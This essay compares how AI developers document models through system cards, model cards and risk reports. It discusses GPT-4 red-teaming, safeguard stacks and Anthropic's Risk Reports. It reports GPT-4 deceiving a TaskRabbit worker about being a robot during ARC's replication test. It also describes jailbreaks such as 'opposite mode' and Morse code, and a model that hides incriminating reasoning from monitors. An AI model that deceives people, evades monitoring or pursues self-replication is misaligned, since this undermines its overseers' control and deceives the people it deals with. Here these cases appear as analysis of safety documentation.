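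Their card presents the results of an audit. Auditors, from inside or outside the organisation, rate a system on 56 criteria arranged in a grid. The rows cover its data, model, code and the system as a whole, and the columns cover development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. The card shows the ratings as coloured arcs in four concentric circles, with red for the worst and green for the best. Adequate documentation of the model, such as a model card, satisfies one of the 56 criteria.

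Many of the other criteria concern what happens after deployment. Auditors would check whether the operators monitor the system's accuracy and fairness, whether they are suitably trained, and whether people harmed by a decision can get a remedy. A system that humans cannot intervene in fails the criterion for human oversight, whatever its purpose. Other criteria cover liability insurance and risk ratings from independent agencies, which Gursoy and Kakadiaris included in anticipation of future practice.

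| | Meta's system card | Gursoy and Kakadiaris's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Explain how a product works | Show how well a system meets standards of accountability |
| Who completes it | The company | Internal or external auditors |
| Main content | Steps, components, predictions and user controls | Ratings on 56 criteria |
| Use in practice | Dozens of public cards | Proposal with a sample card |

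Readers could learn more from the scorecard about whether to trust a system, but it was far from ready for use. Gursoy and Kakadiaris developed the criteria from existing research and revised them with experts from universities, industry and government. They left the detailed rules for rating each criterion, the auditing procedures and the application to real systems to later work. Some ratings would also depend on values, because definitions of fairness can conflict, so they opposed reducing the card to a single score or a pass mark without considering the system's social and legal setting. They also accepted that a product recommender might not need as thorough an audit as a system used in criminal justice.

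### Risk, safeguards and weights

Even for a social media feed, Meta's cards leave out results that the company could reasonably publish. Instagram's internal model cards included a bias assessment, but the public feed cards don't report whether the ranking works equally well for different groups. The pilot names the filter and the demotion rules, and the 2026 feed cards mention unspecified "integrity processes", but neither reports error rates or describes any attempt to get harmful content past these safeguards.

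The cards contain even less about the weights. They don't identify the exact versions of the models, describe their architecture or state who can obtain copies. Someone who wants to see fewer videos hardly needs this information, but it matters much more for a general-purpose language model because its weights also work without the company's filters. Meta's format is best at explaining deployment, mainly from the point of view of someone who already uses the product.

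Meta now reports risk tests of its language models in separate documents. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and presents the evidence behind the decision to release the Muse Spark model in Meta's AI assistant. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers a later version, states that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before mitigation and that several layers of protection reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". OpenAI calls its documents with such results system cards, but Meta did not use that name for either report.

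## What did OpenAI's GPT-4 system card change?

OpenAI began using the name "system card" about two months after Meta's paper. In April 2022, it published *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, a document about its image generator DALL·E 2. The references in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) show that the document's file was named "system-card". Not everyone used the new name at first, and Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) called the same document a model card. OpenAI developed the form much further in March 2023, in the card it published with its language model GPT-4.

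### A preview for 400 people

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2, or try to make it fail or cause harm. One of their main suggestions, which OpenAI followed, was to give only trusted users access at first. When Vox reported on the preview, about 400 people could use DALL·E 2: staff, board members, and academics and artists whom OpenAI had chosen. None could use it commercially. Their advice changed the terms of access rather than the model's weights, and the 2019 model card template had no section for such a decision.

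OpenAI's document on DALL-E included images of lawyers and flight attendants that showed the model's gender and racial bias. OpenAI also conceded in the document that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* describes the safeguards OpenAI had placed around the model: filters on prompts and uploads, a limit on the number of images per request, a content policy and human review of questionable images.

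A month into the preview, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had created more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. These figures come from a safeguard in use with real users, but they don't include the violations that the monitoring missed.

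OpenAI later made another change to the product outside the model. When a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender, a new technique made the results more diverse. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes the change as made "at the system level" and reports that users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Researchers soon noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to be covertly adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts, according to a *New Scientist* report listed in the AI Incident Database's *DALL-E 2 Reported for Gender and Racially Biased Outputs*.

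### GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch

OpenAI released GPT-4 with two documents. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers what the model can do but omits its size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers the risks and what the company did about them. Its first footnote credits the 2019 model card paper, Meta's post on system cards and the DALL·E 2 document, and includes "use policies, access controls, and monitoring for abuse" as part of the system. OpenAI used "system" to mean one model and the protections around it, whereas Meta had used it to mean the many models and rules that jointly produce a feed.

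Most of the card compares two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch. Both build on a base model that OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and that only predicts the next word. OpenAI trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch, the version for release, had more training to make it helpful and harmless. OpenAI left the base model out of the comparison because the outside experts found it hard to use.

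For the additional training, human trainers wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjusted GPT-4 to give answers that the second model rated highly. The process left gaps wherever the instructions to the trainers were vague, and it made the early model refuse some harmless requests.

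To correct these faults, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a classifier. Following a written set of rules, it classified each answer as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe response. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests as very similar but harmless ones, so that GPT-4 could learn to tell the two apart.

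All of this changes the weights, so comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch mainly provides evidence about model-level safeguards, unlike comparing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights.

The card compares answers to the same prompts from GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch, the released version. Asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, GPT-4-early offered suggestions and GPT-4-launch refused. OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns, so they can't show how often either version fails. Some examples also show problems with the released version. GPT-4-launch wrote a program that calculates a person's attractiveness from gender and race, with a note that the subject was controversial.

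### What the outside experts tested

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. It acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its selection process favoured risks already familiar to academics and AI companies. The experts used early versions of GPT-4 and forerunners of the launch version. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes the work of one of them, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies how AI could affect the risk of unintended conflict. She spent about 10 hours testing the model, mostly in its "non-safety" version. Testing that version was a sensible way to find out what information GPT-4 could produce, but it revealed less about what the public would be able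 to get from it.

The card covers twelve risk areas. Five mainly concern the content of answers: hallucinations (invented facts), harmful content, bias, disinformation and privacy. Four concern what someone might do with the model or what it might do by itself: weapons, cybersecurity, risky emergent behaviours such as seeking power, and interactions with other systems. The other three are economic impacts, the acceleration of AI development and users' overreliance on the model. Most of the twelve would have gone under ethical considerations in the 2019 model card template, and few are easy to measure with an error rate for each group of people.

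Red teamers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making the information less accurate. But its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and the testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It could draft convincing phishing emails if given background on the target.

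In another test, a red teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them, creating a system that OpenAI had not built. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, this system found alternative compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier required a university or laboratory address. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised the buyer as a researcher or made a mistake. Testing GPT-4 alone would not have revealed the abilities that the tools added or the weak check at the supplier.

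### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could replicate and acquire resources without human help by placing it in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

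ARC divided the problem into smaller tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity and hiring people for small jobs. In the best-known example, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason aloud, the model produced a plan to hide that fact. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

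ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the overall task, although the model succeeded at one step of that much longer process, the deception over the CAPTCHA. The result is limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and tested earlier snapshots (saved states of the weights) rather than the released version, GPT-4-launch. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem solving, two areas that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of GPT-4-launch would require tests of the final version and fine-tuning by ARC.

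Later work by ARC's evaluation team supports the original finding, at least for casual users. In *ARC Evals new report*, which covers agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the team judged it highly unlikely that casual users could bring these models close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. It also found that the agents' results depended heavily on the prompts and software around the model, and that fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could increase the abilities relevant to replication.

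### The results and their baselines

The card reports several figures for the released model.

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less | GPT-3.5 |
| Handling sensitive requests according to policy | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on the RealToxicityPrompts dataset | 0.73% | 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 model |
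| Avoiding additions to a text it was given | 29 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 model |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions | About 60% | 30% for an earlier version |
| Answers that human raters preferred | 70.2% and 61.1% | Two versions of GPT-3.5 |

The card focuses on GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch, but almost all of these figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an older and less capable model. They show that OpenAI's new product behaved better than its previous one, but they don't separate the effect of the safety work from the effect of using a more capable model. A comparison with GPT-4-early would have helped to do that.

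The 82% figure is also a relative reduction. A fall from 50% of requests to 9% and a fall from 5% to 0.9% are both 82% reductions, and readers have to estimate the actual rates from a bar chart. The toxicity result is clearer because the text gives both rates. GPT-4 produced toxic text about once in 137 attempts, compared with about once in 15 for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI compared preferences fairly carefully. It collected 5,214 prompts from users and showed raters the answers in random order, without revealing which model had written them. It measured hallucinations partly by having GPT-4 judge whether an answer added information that was not in the text provided. Human raters checked this too, but a model may well overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

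OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), the public page introducing the model, repeated the 82% figure and called GPT-4 "40% more likely to produce factual responses" than GPT-3.5. The 40% figure probably corresponds to the card's 19-point gain. The two figures would agree if GPT-3.5 had scored a little under 50%, but neither document gives that score.

### A page about the rest of the system

All the figures in the table measure the model's answers. The "System Safety" section, which covers protections outside the model, takes up about one page of text in a card of nearly 30 pages. It describes OpenAI's usage policies, human reviewers and classifiers for detecting violations. OpenAI may warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly break the rules. The company also investigates unusual traffic to find new kinds of abuse, and offers some of its classifiers to developers to use in their own products. It had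 used GPT-4 to build new classifiers faster, by finding gaps in the written policies and labelling training examples.

The system card describes what sort of protections existed, but not how well they worked. It doesn't give the share of harmful requests that the classifiers detect, their false alarm rate, or the number of accounts OpenAI had banned. OpenAI also used one of its moderation classifiers to measure GPT-4's output, but the card doesn't report how often that classifier was wrong. Some of these figures would have been hard to produce before launch, but OpenAI had already monitored GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and it had published a few comparable numbers for DALL·E 2.

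The missing figures matter because the card shows that people could get past the model's refusals. In one example, a prompt instructed GPT-4-launch to answer both normally and in an "opposite mode", and the "opposite mode" answer contained racist claims. Instructions in the system prompt were among the most effective attacks. Downstream developers write their own system prompts, so OpenAI would have needed monitoring or other checks to catch the attacks that refusals missed. It therefore recommended several layers of defence, but readers can't tell how much the layers beyond refusals added.

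The card also excludes custom fine-tuning and GPT-4's image input, though OpenAI later published a separate card for image input. Omitting fine-tuning was the bigger problem, because the card's safety argument relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI noted that this training changes a model's behaviour while its underlying capabilities "remain latent", so further training might bring the harmful behaviour back. OpenAI had also designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and did not know how reliable they were in other languages.

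### A launch decision and a user guide

Meta wrote its cards for people who want to understand or adjust their feeds, whereas OpenAI wrote much of the GPT-4 card for researchers, policymakers and other developers. OpenAI expected readers to understand terms such as reinforcement learning. The GPT-4 card includes test results and examples of failure, which Meta's cards lack, but it doesn't explain what happens to a request in ChatGPT the way Meta's cards explain feeds.

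OpenAI used the card to argue for releasing GPT-4. It set out the dangers, the measures it had taken and the problems that remained, and described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use. The card thus added the reasons for a release, which the 2019 template had left out. But OpenAI did not specify a test result that would have made it delay or cancel the launch. It wrote that safety must be assured above a "safety critical threshold" but did not define the threshold.

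Publishing a system card still left the decision to release GPT-4 to OpenAI's judgement, as the section on acceleration shows. OpenAI worried that the release might push competitors to move faster and take less care. It asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce it. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and went ahead in March. It may have had good reasons, such as the benefits of the product or doubts about the forecasts, which it called experimental, but it doesn't explain in the card how it weighed them.

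The GPT-4 system card that OpenAI hosts contains a passage about people using Morse code to get around refusals to make images with DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 came out more than six months after GPT-4, so OpenAI evidently added the passage later, but the card gives no date for the change. Anyone who treats the card as a record of what OpenAI knew in March 2023 could be misled. Meta's ranking cards, by contrast, show when Meta last updated them.

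### How critics received the card

Some readers welcomed the access OpenAI had given outsiders. On launch day, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *GPT-4* singled out ARC's test as potentially good cooperation between organisations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said the card might be the first Silicon Valley product announcement to cite NATO's definition of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

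Others thought the safety work was inadequate. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up Against The NIST AI Risk Management Framework?* compared the work with voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It found that the controls were not robust and called the methods for preventing bad behaviour "leaky and imperfect", citing the attractiveness program as an example. It also quoted ARC's view that its own testing had been insufficient. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had been on the red team, argued that this kind of testing had to go further.

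OpenAI could fairly reply that it had disclosed many of these weaknesses itself. The attractiveness program comes from the card, and the abstract calls the safety measures "limited" and "brittle in some cases". Providing the information that critics use as their best examples is part of a system card's purpose. But this is a better defense of the card than of the release. OpenAI could have let ARC test the final version before launch, and admitting that the test was incomplete did not strengthen the evidence.

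Another red teamer, Nathan Labenz, said the early model would help with anything, including planning a terrorist attack, and that a later "safety" version was almost the same. He took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. He recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the board was unaware of the ways around GPT-4's safeguards and had not tried the model before its early release. Labenz did his tests before OpenAI had finished GPT-4-launch, so they don't contradict the card's examples of refusals. They do suggest that the people overseeing the company knew less about the model at that stage than its outside testers did, a problem that documentation alone can't solve.

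### From a page to a stack

OpenAI gave more space to the system around the model in its next major image card, published for DALL·E 3 in October 2023. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 turned the user's request into a detailed prompt for DALL·E 3. OpenAI listed the protections near the start of the card, under the heading "Mitigation Stack".

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Training data filters | Remove some explicit images before training |
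| ChatGPT refusals | Decline to write prompts for some sensitive images |
| Prompt classifiers | Identify messages that may break the usage policy |
| Blocklists | Screen text against lists of terms in various categories |
| Prompt transformations | Rewrite requests, for instance to remove a public figure's name |
| Image classifiers | Check finished images and block some before the user sees them |

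The card also reports tests of some of these layers. OpenAI tested the launch version on 500 real prompts that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component, including its output classifier, refused 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced other images. On a separate set of 500 artificial prompts, the share of images showing public figures fell from 2.5% in the early version to none at launch. The comparison of early and launch versions now covered protections outside the model as well as the model's weights.

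OpenAI reported that, on one test set, the final version of its classifier for sexual images caught 88.1% of such images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others. Early versions had often missed pictures in which only a small area was explicit, so OpenAI created new training examples by pasting explicit images into parts of harmless ones. It also pasted harmless images into other harmless ones so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn to detect pasting. On a difficult set of 64 images, this and other changes raised the number caught from 1 to 50.

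Some of the results show that a safeguard caused new problems. To make pictures of people more diverse, ChatGPT added details to vague prompts, but it sometimes added them where they didn't belong. When asked for tiny potato kings, it included a Filipino man and a white woman among the potato citizens. OpenAI also tested several ways of rewriting prompts. The best scored 77.1 on its internal measure, but OpenAI launched with one that scored 64.0 because extra rewriting would have made the system slower and more complex. A card for the image model alone could easily have left out this product choice.

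OpenAI has kept this structure for later image and video generators. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) has a section called "Safety Stack", followed by sections on usage policies and on ways to show where a video came from. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a safety stack built on the same foundations as the previous version's.

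## How do developers use the two names today?

OpenAI still publishes a system card with each major product, from Sora 2 in 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In August 2025, however, it went back to the older name, "model card", for two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and explained why. Other developers follow different practices, mostly without explaining them, and several now split their reporting across more than one document.

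### Why gpt-oss has a model card

In the introduction to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI explains that it chose the name "model card" because the models would become part of many different systems, whose builders and maintainers would make their own decisions about safety. OpenAI had trained the models to follow its policies by default, but after the release it could not add protections or stop an attacker from training out the models' refusals. It warned that some developers and businesses would need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's API and products.

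The document's contents are closer to the GPT-4 system card than to the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI's full version is about 30 pages long. It describes the architecture and training, then reports tests for forbidden content, invented facts, bias and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A long section applies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework (a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards). An appendix shows which outside recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it did not.

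OpenAI also used the card to justify the release. To imitate an attacker, it trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in one of two dangerous areas, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even these copies fell short of the framework's "High" level. OpenAI then ran the biology tests on other open models, and on most tests at least one of them scored close to the altered copy. OpenAI therefore argued that its release would add little to the biological capabilities already available for download.

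The main omission, compared with the DALL·E 3 system card, is protections outside the model. The contents list has no section on classifiers, account monitoring or enforcement. OpenAI could hardly have written one, since it doesn't operate any of these for downloaded copies.

### Is OpenAI's reason a good one?

Taken literally, the reason would also apply to GPT-4, which companies built into a wide range of products with their own system prompts and safety decisions, yet OpenAI called that document a system card. Control seems to be a better basis for the distinction. When a company uses GPT-4 through the API, every request goes to OpenAI, which can screen it, improve its classifiers or close the account. OpenAI can't do any of this when someone runs gpt-oss on their own computers. On this reading, OpenAI writes a system card when it operates some of the safeguards itself, and a model card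 when other people will operate all of them.

That rule fits GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI released with a model card, but not InstructGPT, a served model that also had a model card in January 2022. OpenAI only began using the name "system card" three months later, so the exception is weak evidence of how it has used the two names since.

Even for gpt-oss, the model and the system are hard to separate completely. OpenAI trained the models to browse the web and run Python code, and supplied reference software for both tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, OpenAI reports these scores at the highest reasoning setting:

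| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 17.3% |

The small model with tools scored higher than the large model without them. A company that uses the small model without those tools, or with worse ones, can't expect the higher scores, even though they appear in a model card.

OpenAI's choice of name also leaves a gap in documentation. If a start-up offers a chatbot built on gpt-oss, its customers can read OpenAI's model card and still know nothing about the start-up's filters, system prompt or monitoring. By OpenAI's reasoning, the start-up is the one in a position to write a system card. OpenAI told deployers that they might need more safeguards, but it didn't ask them to document any when it explained the name.

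### Anthropic's change of name

Anthropic started with model cards. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, a statement from the time of Claude 2, the company promised one with every future release. The cards would cover a model's intended purpose, limitations, training data and performance, much like those in the 2019 proposal.

Anthropic often added to an old card instead of writing a new one. It documented Claude 2.1 in an appendix, explaining that this was not a new base model. In June 2024, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gave a similar reason, that the model was an evolution of the Claude 3 family, even though it outperformed Anthropic's previous best model. In October 2024, another addendum, titled *Model Card Addendum*, covered Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

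Anthropic began using the name "system card" in February 2025 with the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Neither the abstract nor the introduction explains the change. The abstract mentions reducing harm through "surrounding safeguards systems" as well as training, which would have been a sensible reason for the new name. But the introduction also calls the document "this model card" at one point, so Anthropic may not have considered the difference very important.

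The older documents already covered protections outside the model. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, from March 2024, is called a model card but also describes automated systems that detect violations of the usage policy as they happen. When these systems flag a prompt, the model receives an instruction to respond more cautiously. In severe cases Anthropic blocks the response, and it may cut off users who repeatedly break the rules. The card also covers the gradual expansion of access, human checks on the classifiers' accuracy and server security. Its sentence about classifiers that continuously monitor prompts and outputs is almost identical to the one in the 2025 system card.

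The documents changed in 2025 in ways the name doesn't reflect. Anthropic explained much more fully how it had decided to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tested six snapshots, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the final model, and gave its decision-makers the highest scores any snapshot had reached. One team ran the tests, another criticised the findings, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision.

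Anthropic's website mixes the two names. One version of its documentation menu lists the *Claude 3 model card* directly above the "Claude 3.7 system card", and a later page lists eight system cards under the heading "Model cards". Readers mix them too, as in a LessWrong post that calls the September 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a "200+ page model card".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could reasonably be called either a system card or a model card. The name "system card" suits it because it covers two configurations with the same weights, and Anthropic states which of them it used for each set of tests. However, more than half of the roughly 210 pages are about alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare and its capabilities, and most of this concerns the model itself. Tests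 of how much the cybersecurity safeguards cover, and how well they withstand attack, take up about seven pages.

### Google, Meta and open-weight developers

Google still uses the name "model card", which its researchers proposed in 2019. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* includes both in its comparison. Gemini 3 Pro runs only on Google's servers, so by OpenAI's reasoning it should have a system card. Developers therefore use "model card" for both open-weight models and a served model like Gemini 3 Pro.

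Splitting the material into two documents lets a customer choosing a model read a short card without working through tests about weapons or loss of control. It also makes the reasoning behind a release harder to check. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes judging safety documents by whether an outsider can get from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. With two documents, the reader has to find both and make sure they describe the same version of the model.

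Meta invented the system card but publishes the risk tests of its Muse models under other names. Someone who searches Meta's website for system cards will find a description of the Instagram feed but could miss the Muse tests.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral all share weights on Hugging Face, which labels the description of each model "Model Card". The description could be a few lines of installation instructions or a detailed evaluation, so readers can't tell from the label what its writer decided to disclose.

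### Risk Reports

Anthropic also divides its reporting, but into documents about one release and documents about the whole company. It began with reports on single models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic promised a separate report on sabotage, meaning harm the model might deliberately or inadvertently do from inside an organisation that relies on it. Anthropic had decided to write such reports for all its more capable models to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective" judgements about whether each one had crossed a threshold. In the February 2026 report, it argued that the risk was very low but not negligible.

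Later that month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a new version of its frontier safety framework, made broader reports a regular requirement. A Risk Report must appear every three to six months and cover every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that could pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must describe its safeguards, discuss their effectiveness and judge the remaining risk. It must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The company can redact sensitive passages from the public version but must show where.

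Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, explained how it went beyond the company's system cards. The cards assessed some dimensions of risk, particularly what the models could do. The Risk Report also examined deployment safeguards and the security of the weights, included models that only Anthropic's staff used, and assessed the overall risk. This division is strange because the name "system card" suggests a document that covers safeguards. The cards do discuss them, but Anthropic evidently thought that the cards alone didn't give a complete account of risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise notes that the two kinds of document overlap and that the Risk Reports go further in assessing the overall level of risk.

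A report on all of a developer's models can reveal weak points that a card for the newest one would miss. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had classifiers that blocked dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic tested these classifiers by red teaming them and rewarding people who found flaws. The older Claude Sonnet 4, still in commercial use, had less extensive protections. A potential attacker can choose either model, so the overall risk from Anthropic's models depends partly on whether the older one is capable enough to help. Anthropic considered both models and judged the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible.

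Anthropic writes in its September 2026 system card that, with a Risk Report as the baseline, a system card can concentrate on what a new model changes. For example, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better than earlier models at acting covertly, and Anthropic explained why it didn't think this raised the risk above the level in its August Risk Report.

This avoids a lot of repetition, but a card can become misleading when the baseline changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares the new model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers of only the Opus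 5 card would not know about the revision.

Risk Reports can also cover models that have no system card. Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, but the August report covers "Model 2", an internal model that it had no plans to release. According to Axios, this model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. If "deployment" includes use inside the company, as it does throughout the Responsible Scaling Policy, then a document tied to public releases will not cover every deployment. If Anthropic determines between Risk Reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

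Anthropic still writes separate risk documents for individual models. Its *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, covers Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic revised the document three days later and put a dated list of the changes at the front. A similar list would have helped readers of the GPT-4 system card.

### Short summaries and safety sites

Few people will read a 200-page card, so OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish summaries. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra consists of seven numbered points and a link to the full system card. The first point is that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the other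 points describe improvements.

OpenAI deserves some credit for including an unfavourable result in such a short document, but the overview has too few figures to replace the card. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Without the number of flags for either model, readers can't tell whether this behaviour was common or rare.

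One safeguard in the overview also shows why it is getting harder to sort documents into "model" and "system". OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The flag comes from outside the model but the stricter behaviour comes from the weights, so a card about only one of these parts would not explain how the safeguard works.

OpenAI also has a separate deployment safety website, where it hosts the gpt-oss model card as linked web pages. OpenAI declined to call the document a system card, but much of it is about whether the company could safely release the weights, so the website's name describes the document's purpose better than its title does.

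Anthropic publishes summaries called Model Reports on its Transparency Hub. For each model, Anthropic (2026) gives a description, the acceptable uses, the release date, the training data and selected test results. Of Anthropic's current documents, these summaries have the headings closest to those of the 2019 model card, though they lack a section on factors. Yet some of the results are about finished products. In a test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time through the API with no added instructions, which is the figure a company building on the API would need. For someone using Anthropic's own chat service, the relevant figure is 60.2%, measured with a system prompt that told the model to engage evenly with different viewpoints.

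### What can a reader learn from the name?

| Developer | Name of main document | Subject | Companion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, served models | System card | A model and the protections OpenAI operates | Safety overview for GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Model card | Open weights, including tests of altered copies | Web version on the deployment safety site |
| Anthropic | Model card until 2024, system card since 2025 | Each new release, sometimes in two configurations | Risk Reports and Model Reports |
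| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Model card | A served model | Report under the Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Safety & Preparedness Report | A model, its risks and the decision to release it | Evaluation Report for version 1.1 |
| Meta, social media | System card | How a product ranks or recommends content | Separate cards for other products |
| Uploaders to Hugging Face | Model card | Whatever the uploader describes | Depends on the uploader |

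The name is most informative for OpenAI's recent releases, where it shows whether OpenAI or someone else will run the safeguards. For Anthropic, it mainly shows whether the document was published before or after February 2025. The Gemini 3 Pro model card and Anthropic's system cards all describe served models with private weights, so their different names don't reflect a difference in how people get access to the models.

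A model card or system card may also leave out part of the developer's case for releasing a model. A reader also needs the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro and the latest Risk Report for a new Claude model. The gpt-oss card contains much of OpenAI's case for publishing the weights, but someone using a product built on them still needs information from the company that runs the product.

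## What do the cards reveal about weights and training?

The 2019 template called for a model's version and type and, where possible, a detailed description of its training data. OpenAI gave GPT-2's size in its model card and also published GPT-3's size, but not GPT-4's. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the design behind most language models, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) using public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI withheld any further details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

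OpenAI also planned to share more technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Outsiders could only estimate GPT-4's size. The GPT-4 report has a graph showing that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but the graph shows computing power only relative to GPT-4's own total. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated from this graph that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters. A model that large would have needed about 60 times as much text as was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. The estimate fell to about 1.1 trillion on the assumption that only part of the model processes each token.

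### Three recent documents

How much OpenAI discloses now depends on whether it releases the weights. Its gpt-oss model card contains many of the facts it withheld for GPT-4, while its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains even less information than the GPT-4 report. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has more about data than the Astra card but nothing about size. The table compares the three documents' sections on the model and its training.

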